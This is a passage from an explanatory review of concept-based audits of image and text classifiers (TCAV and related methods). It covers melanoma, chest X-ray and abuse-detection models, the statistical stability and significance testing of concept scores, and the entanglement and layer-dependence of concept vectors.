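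A recent experiment shows that the concern is justified. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect a single sign instead of melanoma, so they knew which concept an audit should find. One classifier learned to separate images with high and low values of blue-whitish veil. But veils are rare, and the two groups of images differed much more in their blood vessels (by 1.22 standard deviations) than in the veil (0.33). TCAV still ranked the veil as the most important concept. Rahman and colleagues call this result circular, because the TCAV example images and the training labels came from the same source and shared the same confounding.

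They then built 16 better control classifiers, four for each of four signs, using pairs of images that differed in the target sign but matched in the other six signs and in diagnosis. TCAV identified the target in 11 of the 16. It failed for all four classifiers that used a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and for one of the others. An audit that used generated images with more or less of each sign succeeded for all 16. The labels in this experiment came from a model rather than dermatologists, and the TCAV results apply only to the versions and layers tested. Still, agreement with clinical criteria is weaker evidence when a method misses almost a third of the answers researchers already know.

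Other audits check whether a classifier relies on improper grounds. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined a melanoma classifier without using CAVs. For each of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, they collected the image patches that activated it most. They then used a second model, which links skin images with text, to match the patches to descriptions such as "irregular streaks" or "ruler". Separately, they calculated how much each neuron contributed to the classifier's decisions.

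Some important neurons responded to spurious cues. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma". Dreyer and colleagues then directly tested whether the classifier relied on these cues by pasting rulers and plasters into clean pictures and giving others a reddish tint. The classifier was highly sensitive to these changes.

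Switching off the 40 neurons linked to spurious cues barely helped. The reddish tint still reduced accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Information about colour must also have reached the output through other neurons that the audit had missed. Retraining the classifier on pictures with randomly added artefacts worked much better.

If red skin counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should make harmless lesions easier to classify correctly, but accuracy fell. A tint over the whole picture may affect the network differently from naturally red skin around a lesion. The experiment therefore confirms that colour affects this classifier, but not that the audit described the effect correctly.

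### Race and sex in chest X-rays

Researchers have studied race and sex in chest X-rays mostly by testing whether a disease model encodes them. Gichoya and colleagues found that they could predict race from a disease model's features, and concluded that such models risk using race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues showed that this test cannot show that a model uses the information it encodes (see the earlier discussion of encoding).

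Newer models may encode demographic information even more strongly. Many recent systems build on a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that one such model separated patients by sex and race more clearly than a network trained only to detect disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares another foundation model with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays and describes its encoding of demographic information as beyond human levels.

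#### Removing the encoded information

Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether models use patient characteristics, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used six foundation models and 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. Their test works like Sharma's, described earlier, but covers 24 characteristics, which they removed from the features one at a time.

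| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Average loss in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex best, but removing it had almost no effect on performance. Removing heart failure reduced performance the most, even though it was harder to read from the features. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a disease in the patient records explained about half of the variation in these losses. A patient's sex is of little use to a classifier if men and women have a condition about equally often.

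This is evidence that these models don't rely heavily on race and sex, but it has two limits. The removal was linear and, as in Sharma's study, left information behind, so a small neural network could still identify sex and race with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. Yeonsu Kim and colleagues also kept the foundation models fixed, whereas hospitals often use models that developers have trained further for the task.

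The result also differs from Sharma's, where removing age and sex together lowered accuracy in every chest X-ray model. Age may explain much of the difference, since removing age alone in the newer study lowered AUC by 0.012, far more than removing sex did.

#### Ranking and the decision threshold

A small loss in AUC does not rule out every kind of bias. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but a hospital also needs a threshold above which the model reports a disease. Suppose a model raises the pneumonia logit of every patient in one group by the same amount. The ranking within the group and the group's AUC stay the same, but more of its healthy patients cross the threshold and receive a false alarm.

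Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern across 117 chest X-ray models. They compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between groups in either hospital. In one hospital, however, 107 models had significantly different false positive rates between groups. The false positive rate is the share of X-rays with no finding that the model wrongly flags. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 such X-rays. In the other hospital, 54 models had significantly different rates, and the median gap across all models was 6 per 100.

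The groups were small, so the models may perform unequally even though no difference in AUC was found. In the first hospital, a typical model would have needed a gap of about 0.08 to reach significance. The difference in false alarms may also arise without the models using race, because one group's patients may be more seriously ill or have other conditions that resemble the disease. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients in the same hospital and age band whose X-rays showed the same view, the false-alarm gap remained significant in 88 models, but they could not account for every difference between the groups.

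Glocker and colleagues had found earlier that the make-up of the test set explains part of such gaps. They examined the label "no finding", for which a false positive means the model calls a sick patient healthy. They set one threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. Black patients had a rate of 23% in one dataset and 25% in the other. After the researchers resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease prevalence, these rates fell to 20% and 21%.

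Two results on erasing demographic information may also differ because one depends on a threshold and the other on ranking. Askari and Golnari found that erasing sex, race and age narrowed the gaps between age groups in missed disease, which depend on a threshold. Yeonsu Kim and colleagues erased age, heart failure and another heart condition, and found that the AUC gaps between age groups and between the sexes did not narrow overall. Both can be true if the erased information mainly shifts a whole group's scores up or down, which changes how many patients cross the threshold but not how they rank within the group.

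#### Preventing the encoding

Some researchers try to make the model encode less racial information in the first place. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On images from a new hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the features fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic performance barely fell (0.742 against 0.738). On images from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the encoding of race.

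Sutariya and Petersen present cropping as a way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they mainly measure how strongly models encode race. A better test is whether performance gaps between racial groups shrink as encoding falls. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes such a test, which correlates how strongly models encode a characteristic with how fairly they perform. In Sutariya and Petersen's results, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the new hospital but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 at the original one.

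### Abuse classifiers and negative emotion

Words such as "disgusting" help online platforms' classifiers find abusive posts, but they also appear in posts that object to abuse. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language Classifiers* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues examined whether classifiers take the context into account.

They describe the problem as false global sufficiency. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every input with the concept has the label. Negative emotion is not sufficient for abuse, because many sentences that express it are harmless. A classifier has learned a false global sufficiency if such a concept triggers the label whatever the context. This differs from relying on a spurious cue, such as a ruler beside a mole, because negative emotion is relevant to abuse but the classifier gives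 it too much weight.

#### The test set

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested three public classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa. They called the classifiers Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, after the data each was trained on. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Of the 280 sentences, 140 were hateful descriptions of a group, such as a statement that its members are disgusting. The other 140 used similar words to object to such statements, for example by telling someone to stop calling the group disgusting.

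A classifier gives each sentence a probability of being abusive, and a platform chooses the threshold above which to flag it. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1, took the area under the curve, and subtracted it from 1. The result is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that treats abusive and non-abusive sentences alike.

This measure has a simple meaning that the paper does not spell out. Let $\bar p_h$ be the average probability that the classifier gives to the hateful sentences and $\bar p_n$ the average for the others. With equal numbers of each, the area works out so that:

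$$\text{false sufficiency} = \frac{1 - (\bar p_h - \bar p_n)}{2}$$

The scores were 0.41 for Civil Comments, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval. On average, Jigsaw therefore gave hateful sentences a probability only about 0.20 higher than it gave sentences that objected to hate. The difference was about 0.18 for Civil Comments and about zero for TweetEval.

One weakness of the measure is that it penalises classifiers whose probabilities lie close together, even if a carefully chosen threshold would tell the classes apart. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence 0.95 and every other sentence 0.90 would score 0.475, although a threshold of 0.93 would separate them perfectly.

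#### The magnitude-based score

Building a test set takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues asked whether concept scores could replace one. They defined a concept with simple sentences that use a word for disgust or anger to describe a protected group, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. They measured each classifier's sensitivity to this concept on 2,000 tweets.

Alongside the ordinary TCAV score, the researchers used a magnitude-based score, which adds up the positive sensitivities instead of counting them and divides by the number of all inputs:

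$$\text{magnitude score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s_i > 0} s_i$$

For the four zebra images in the earlier worked example, this gives (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.325. If the sensitivity of image C were 7 instead of 0.7, the result would rise to 1.9, but the TCAV score would not change.

| Classifier | False sufficiency (test set) | TCAV score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 | 0.15 |
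| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 | 0.04 |

The magnitude score ranked the classifiers in the same order as the test set. The TCAV score, which counts only signs, gave the best and the worst classifier the same value, so an auditor using it alone could not have told them apart.

However, this agreement is modest evidence, because two rankings of three classifiers would match by chance one time in six. Civil Comments and Jigsaw also differ very little on both measures, so only TweetEval is clearly separate, with a poor result.

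Nejadgholi and colleagues also ran a more detailed comparison with four separate emotions and groups such as teachers and football players. They wrote 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences for each emotion. Each cell in the table below gives the false sufficiency on these sentences, followed by the magnitude score.

| Emotion | TweetEval | Civil Comments | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
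| Anger | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.05 |
| Sadness | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Fear | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.05 |

TweetEval was again the worst on both measures. But the measures ranked the other two classifiers in opposite orders for every emotion, with Civil Comments doing worse on the test sentences and Jigsaw having the higher magnitude score. For anger, Civil Comments did almost as badly as TweetEval on the test sentences, although its magnitude score was less than an eighth as large. Nejadgholi and colleagues say that the concept scores lead to similar conclusions to the test set, which is true for identifying the worst classifier but not for ranking all three.

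One reason may be that the classifiers' logits have different scales. If one classifier's logits are all twice as large as another's, its magnitude scores will be twice as large too, even if both make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Rahman and colleagues had this problem in their audit, so they divided the effects by the spread of each classifier's logits.

A more basic reason is that the magnitude score does not measure the influence of context. Suppose a classifier adds 5 to the logit for a negative description of a group and subtracts 6 if the sentence objects to that description. It would have a high magnitude score on ordinary tweets but would handle the HateCheck sentences correctly. An auditor needs inputs that vary the context to find out whether context can override a concept.

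#### Who is harmed

People in marginalised groups often use negative words to describe how others treat them. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that society should admit that a group is oppressed. A classifier that reacts to the negative word alone may flag such a post as abusive. If the platform then hides the post, the person who wrote it loses the chance to report discrimination and may even be penalised for abuse. The same classifier may miss a demeaning joke or stereotype about the group if it contains no negative emotion words.

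The study shows how this harm could arise but does not measure how often it does. In the harmless HateCheck sentences, the speaker objects to someone else's insult, and the researchers wrote the sentences about sadness and injustice themselves, for groups such as doctors and teachers. To estimate the harm, an auditor would need to collect real posts in which people describe their own experiences of discrimination and count how many a platform's classifier flags at the threshold the platform uses.

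## How stable the score is, and what its significance test shows

Every TCAV score depends partly on chance, because a different set of random images would give a slightly different CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the runs and use a significance test to keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5.

### The original test

Kim and colleagues typically make 500 runs, each with the same concept images and a new set of random images. A two-sided t-test then compares the average score with 0.5. For $R$ runs with average score $\bar T$ and standard deviation $d$ between runs:

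$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{d / \sqrt{R}}$$

The denominator, called the standard error, estimates how far the average tends to fall from its long-run value by chance. A value of $t$ far from zero gives a small p-value, which is the probability of getting an average at least this far from 0.5 if the long-run value were exactly 0.5. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides this threshold by the number of tests. They set that number to two, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025.

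Software examples and tutorials often use far fewer runs. Kim and colleagues set the number of random experiments to two in the sample code for their official software. With two scores, $t$ has to exceed 12.7 to be significant at 0.05. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* uses ten random sets of 50 images to test three textures for the zebra class. "Striped" and "zigzagged" pass at 0.05, and "dotted" fails.

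### Why more random images may not steady the score

Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much of this variation an auditor can remove by using more random images in each run. They keep the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. If $v_N$ is the resulting CAV and $v_\infty$ is the vector it settles towards, they prove under mild conditions that:

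$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \text{Normal}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth. This is easiest to see with the difference of means, a simple type of CAV that is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the random examples. The first average is fixed, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent examples is $1/N$ times the variance of one.

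Each input's concept sensitivity is the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score behaves differently because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose the noise in an input's sensitivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. The table shows how often the measured sensitivity is positive for different true values.

| True sensitivity | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
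|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If an input's true sensitivity is zero, its estimated sensitivity keeps switching between positive and negative across runs, however many random images the auditor uses. Adding more zebra pictures doesn't average out these changes, because all the pictures in a run share the same CAV and can switch sign together. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of the score can level off even while the CAV keeps getting more precise. If the true sensitivity is small but not zero, the sign eventually settles, but this may take far more examples than an audit uses.

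#### The experiments

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the whole experiment ten times. For images, they tested the concepts of stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared several ways of computing the CAV, including two standard linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, the latter being the default in the original TCAV software.

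They summarised each result with a curve of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that remains however many random examples are used. Their curves for one ResNet-50 layer imply the following changes between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$.

| Type of CAV | Fall in CAV variance | Standard deviation of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 95% | 0.07 to 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 0.07 to 0.04 |
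| Support vector machine | 37% | 0.07 to 0.06 |

If the variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, it would fall by 97%. With the difference of means, the drop is close to that, but with the support vector machine it is not, even though Wenkmann and Garreau describe the $1/N$ pattern as universal. Part of the reason may be randomness in how the software trains the support vector machine, which extra images wouldn't remove. For auditors who use the default software, the choice of method may matter more than the number of images.

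#### The "female" concept in an income classifier

For tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau trained a small network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The records include each person's sex, so they could define the concepts "female" and "male" directly from that column.

The scores were much less stable than those for stripes. At the first hidden layer, the curve for "female" with a support vector machine implies a standard deviation of 0.45 at $N = 10$ and 0.24 at $N = 300$. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, which occurs when the score is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Even with 300 random examples, two runs on the same model could easily give 0.45 and 0.75, so one auditor might report that being female counts slightly against a high income prediction, and another that it counts clearly in favour. With the difference of means,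 the standard deviation at $N = 300$ was about 0.08, but the researchers used a different kind of average for this curve, which tends to give lower values.

### Averaging over runs

Since extra images may not make the score more stable, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over separate runs, as Kim and colleagues do. Averaging $s$ independent scores divides the variance by $s$. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.24, an auditor would need to average about 24 runs to reduce it to 0.05.

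They make two recommendations, depending on what the auditor needs:

- For a stable CAV, for instance to remove a concept from a model, use the difference of means with as many random examples as possible in one run. They cite an estimate that this method is about 46 times faster than logistic regression.
- For a stable TCAV score, divide the random examples among several runs of modest size and average the scores.

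Earlier evidence also favours the difference of means. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Martin (2019) compared ways of computing CAVs and found that this one best reduced the variance of the score and best withstood changes to the example images.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Splitting a fixed number of examples across runs leaves fewer for each, which makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. Their model gives the following results for an auditor with 400 examples, an input with a true sensitivity of 0.1, and the same noise as in the earlier table.

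| How the auditor splits 400 examples | Expected score | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 400 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 10 runs of 40 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 40 runs of 10 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The true sensitivity is positive, so a score without noise would be 1. Averaging forty small runs gives the most repeatable score, but also the one furthest from 1. Both sides are right because Wenkmann and Garreau measure how much the average varies, while Schnoor and colleagues also measure the value it converges to. When possible, an auditor should use many runs with many random examples in each.

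This also means that averaged scores from two audits are comparable only if the audits used similar numbers of examples per run. Otherwise, a concept that scores 0.62 in one audit and 0.74 in the other may have the same effect in both models.

Schnoor and colleagues propose training one CAV on all the examples and estimating how uncertain each input's sensitivity is. Their smooth score weights each input by the probability that its sensitivity is positive. They tested several versions on a bird classifier, using ten attributes and ten species. A version set to reproduce the average of five separate runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary single-run TCAV had the highest. However, smoothing hardly changed how the concepts ranked, so an audit that only ranks clearly different concepts may gain little from it.

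### Significance depends on the number of runs

A significant result means that the average score probably differs from 0.5, but the difference may be tiny. Suppose the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. With ten runs:

$$t = \frac{0.52 - 0.5}{0.1/\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.6$$

The p-value is about 0.54, which is far from significant. With 500 runs, $t$ is about 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. The auditor has only made more runs, with the same classifier, concept and average score. About 100 runs would have been enough for significance at the 0.05 level.

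With 500 runs, even an average of 0.51 would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. An auditor should therefore report the average with a margin of error, such as 0.52 ± 0.01, as well as the p-value, so that readers can see that the score is almost neutral. To learn how strongly the concept affects the logit, they would still need a measure that keeps magnitudes, such as the one Nejadgholi and colleagues used.

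The test also covers only one source of random variation, because the concept images stay the same in every run. The standard error therefore leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this variation matters too, since CAVs generally became more stable with more concept examples.

### Why scores at the last layer are all or nothing

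The test is especially hard to interpret at the last layer before the logits, where, as noted earlier, any single run gives a score of 0 or 1. To see why, let $w$ be the list of weights that the final step uses for "zebra" and $b$ a constant. The zebra logit for an image with activations $a$ is:

$$g(a) = w \cdot a + b$$

The gradient is $w$ for every image, so the sensitivity of image $i$ to a concept with CAV $v$ is:

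$$s_i = \nabla g(a_i) \cdot v = w \cdot v$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $i$, so the score is 1 if $w \cdot v$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, no matter how many zebra pictures are used.

An average of 0.7 over many runs at this layer therefore refers to 70% of the CAVs, not of the zebra images. If every run gives a score of 1, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula for $t$ divides by zero.

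*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that scores move further from the neutral value in layers closer to the output. They think this happens because the remaining part of the network becomes more nearly linear. This explanation supports the earlier caution about the rising race scores for ping-pong balls.

### How a meaningless concept can pass

Kim and colleagues expected a meaningful concept to give consistent scores across runs. But a meaningless concept can too, because its images also stay the same in every run.

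Suppose an auditor picks 50 photographs at random, calls them a concept, and compares them with a new random set of 50 in each run. With a difference-of-means CAV at the last layer, the sensitivity is:

$$w \cdot v = w \cdot \bar a_{\text{concept}} - w \cdot \bar a_{\text{random}}$$

$\bar a$ is the average activation of each set, and $w \cdot \bar a$ is the set's average zebra logit, apart from a constant that cancels out. The score is therefore 1 whenever the concept photographs have a higher average zebra logit than the random ones.

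The 50 concept photographs might by chance include a few more horses or grassy fields than usual. Suppose this puts their average zebra logit one standard error above the average for all photographs, which is an ordinary amount of luck. Their average will then be higher than that of about 84% of the random sets, so the average score will be about 0.84. Over 500 runs, $t$ is about 21, and the meaningless concept easily passes the significance test.

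Such results would be common. If the sets are the same size and their average logits follow a bell curve, a meaningless concept's long-run score at this layer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About nine in ten such concepts would pass the test after 500 runs. Using more random images per run makes the problem worse. With 500 images instead of 50, the example concept's score would rise from 0.84 to 0.999, because the random sets' average logits would vary less and the concept's average would be higher than nearly all of them.

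#### Comparing with random concepts

A score of 0.84 is impressive only if meaningless concepts rarely score that far from 0.5, so auditors need to run some through the same procedure.

Some versions of the test already include random concepts. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which presents a method for images, describes a control group of scores from pairs of random sets. *Explaining Explainability* follows a similar procedure, normally with 30 CAVs per concept. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variance, and requires a p-value below 0.01. The average score for the random CAVs was often very close to 0.5.

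This comparison is useful if a network's random scores do not average 0.5. However, meaningless concepts can still pass, because it compares only the averages of the two groups. In the example above, 30 concept scores averaging 0.84 and 30 random scores averaging 0.5 would give a $t$ of about 3 and a p-value of about 0.005, so the meaningless concept would pass again.

The random concepts average 0.5 as a group because some score high and others low. To see how unusual 0.84 is, the auditor should average each random concept's scores separately, using as many runs as for the real concept, and compare 0.84 with the spread of those averages. In this example, about a third of the random concepts would average at least as far from 0.5 as 0.84 is, so the result would be no evidence that the concept matters.

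### The stricter test in Robust CAV

Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test in a method they call Robust CAV. It works as follows:

1. Train a CAV on the concept images and the comparison images, and compute the score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each image counts as "concept" or "comparison" at random.
3. Train a new CAV on the shuffled labels and compute its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for instance 500 times.
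5. Count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as far from neutral as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

Every shuffle creates a new meaningless concept, so the shuffled scores show how much the result can vary by chance with the choice of images. The test also doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. Pfau and colleagues found that the shuffled scores were not, and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary.

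Robust CAV also changes the score. Its score, like the one in Kim and colleagues' 2017 draft, is based on how much the class probability changes after a full step along the CAV.

To compare the two methods, Pfau and colleagues paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated and counted every significant result as a false positive. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark" at five layers of GoogLeNet.

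| Method | Colours for "apron" | Textures for "great white shark" |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV with t-test | 100% | 100% |
| Robust CAV | 5% | 13% |
| Robust CAV with Bonferroni correction | 0% | 0% |

TCAV found every combination significant, even after the Bonferroni correction. This is close to what we would expect from the calculation for meaningless concepts.

Pfau and colleagues then varied the test and the score separately on the shark textures, without the correction. Using the permutation test with TCAV's own score reduced false positives from 100% to 60%, and using the t-test with Robust CAV's score reduced them to 93%. Using the permutation test with Robust CAV's score reduced them to 13%, so auditors who keep the ordinary score and change only the test should still expect many false positives.

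The experiment is small. Judging by the percentages, it included about 15 tests for the shark and 20 for the apron, in which case 13% is two results. It is also not certain that GoogLeNet makes no use of these concepts. Many aprons are white, for example, so colour might matter a little to that class. Some of TCAV's "false" positives could therefore be real but unimportant effects.

A strict test can also miss real effects. Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments and found that Robust CAV still detected concepts in some layers but not in others, whereas TCAV found all of them significant. They acknowledge that the correct answers are unknown here too, including whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

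The permutation test also can never find a concept significant at the last layer if an auditor uses it with the ordinary TCAV score. Every shuffled CAV there scores exactly 0 or 1, the scores furthest from neutral. The real concept's score can't be more extreme, so the p-value is always 1. The auditor would have to test the size of the sensitivity at that layer instead of its sign.

Like the t-test, the permutation test cannot catch a CAV that consistently points towards the wrong concept.

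### Testing many concepts, classes and layers

Even a valid test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive in one in 20 cases where there is no effect. An audit of 10 concepts, 20 classes and 9 layers involves 1,800 tests, so about 90 would be significant by chance if the classifier ignored all the concepts. At the stricter threshold of 0.01, about 18 still would be. An auditor who reported only the most striking of these could make an unbiased classifier look badly biased.

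The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 0.05 by the number of hypotheses the auditor tests. For 1,800 hypotheses, the threshold is about 0.00003. *Detecting Concepts* recommends the correction in general but skips it in the zebra example because there are only a few random sets. However, the correction depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of random sets. The example tests three concepts, so the threshold should be 0.05 divided by three.

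Kim and colleagues corrected for only two tests, which also looks like too few for their own audit. They compared four races for the ping-pong ball class, and GoogLeNet has nine main blocks plus the logits, so they could have run as many as 40 tests for that class. With 40 tests at a threshold of 0.025, an average of one would be significant by chance, even if the t-test worked as intended.

A proper correction can take a lot of computation with a permutation test. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, which is far too coarse for a threshold of 0.00003. The auditor would need at least 36,000 shuffles for each combination of concept and layer, or more than three million CAVs for the whole audit. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of shuffles must grow in proportion to the number of layers tested, so total computing time can grow with the square of the number of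 layers. They save time by stopping once enough shuffled scores have exceeded the real one to rule out significance, which makes their test about four times faster than TCAV on average.

An easier solution is to run fewer tests. An auditor who suspects a link between "female" and "apron" can choose one concept, one class and two or three layers before looking at any scores, and then needs to correct for only two or three tests. If the suspicion came from browsing hundreds of scores, the auditor has to correct for all of them or repeat the test with new images.

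## Whether a concept vector represents the concept it is named after

A concept's score can be stable across runs and still measure something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose an auditor defines "female" with photographs of women, many of them in kitchens, and tests the class "apron". Over 500 runs the score averages 0.97, well outside the spread of scores for random concepts. But every run uses the same photographs of women, so more runs cannot establish whether the score reflects women or kitchens.

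Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways a vector can fail to match its label in *Explaining Explainability*. It can overlap with related concepts, mean different things in different layers, or depend on where in the picture the concept appears. They tested ResNet-50 and small networks trained on Elements, a set of artificial pictures they designed. Each picture shows four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. They chose which combinations define each class, so they knew what an accurate network had to recognise.

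### Overlap with related concepts

A vector is entangled with a second concept if pictures of the second concept also score higher on it than other pictures do. For example, the "female" vector is entangled with "kitchen" if pictures of kitchens score higher on it than pictures taken elsewhere. To see how this arises, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity.

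| Version | Rule for the training pictures | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All combinations equally common | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| 3 | Only triangles can be red, and all of them are | Nearly as high as for two vectors of the same concept |

Nicolson and colleagues then computed scores for the class "striped triangles". In version 1, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high at several layers, but in version 2 "red" did too. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so they think it unlikely that the network used colour. They attribute the high score for "red" to the overlap between the vectors.

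Perfect accuracy shows only that the network can identify striped triangles without red. In version 2 every red object is a triangle, so red reliably indicates a triangle, and the network might still raise the logit slightly when red is present. Recolouring the triangles would show whether it does.

Vectors can also point away from each other. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the "red" vector pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", so it meant "red, and neither blue nor green". If the auditor's random photographs include many men, the "female" vector will partly mean "not male". If the apron logit falls when a man appears, "female" would then get a high score even if women had no effect on the logit.

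Real photographs have the same problem. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, and their vectors pointed in similar directions. Erogullari and colleagues propose adjusting all the vectors together until they are at right angles. They add a penalty to the quantity that the training procedure minimises:

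$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how badly the vectors fit their own concepts. Each row of $C$ is one CAV, so $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair, while $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty therefore grows as different vectors move further from right angles, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In tests on two types of network, the vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles to each other and still detected their concepts nearly as well as before.

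A simpler correction, for just two vectors, subtracts from one its overlap with the other. In the earlier kitchen example, the "female" CAV was (0.6, 0.8), where the first number stood for women and the second for kitchens. If the "kitchen" vector is (0, 1), the correction leaves (0.6, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. An apron logit that depends only on kitchens then correctly has zero sensitivity to "female".

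The correction fails if the second vector also mixes concepts. If most of the auditor's kitchen photographs contained women, the "kitchen" vector might also be (0.6, 0.8), and the subtraction would leave nothing. Making the vectors perpendicular can also be a mistake, because some concepts overlap in meaning. A "beard" vector with no "male" component may describe something the network never represents.

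### Different layers, different meanings

A score describes one layer, although auditors usually want to know about the whole network. Let $f$ stand for the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector $v_1$ in the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ in the later one consistent if, for any activations $a$:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of $v_1$. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to have this form. For example, many replace negative activations with zero. Suppose $v_1$ adds 0.5 to one activation. If the activation was 1, the result after this replacement rises from 1 to 1.5. If it was −1, it becomes −0.5, which is still negative, so the result stays at 0. No single $v_2$ can match both changes.

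The experiments supported this. In ResNet-50, the vectors for "striped" in different layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but not exactly, even when the researchers optimised them to match. The scores could also differ sharply between layers. Linear classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, yet "striped" scored high for tigers and leopards only at a layer near the output, and these classes seemed insensitive to stripes at earlier layers. In one Elements network, "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next.

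To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $p$ of layers at which a concept scores above the average for random concepts, and computed:

$$\text{consistency} = \lvert 2p - 1 \rvert$$

Consistency is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. A split of six layers against two gives 0.5. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50. However, 23% of concept-class combinations in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 had a consistency of 0.5 or less. Two auditors who picked different layers for such a combination could easily have reported opposite findings.

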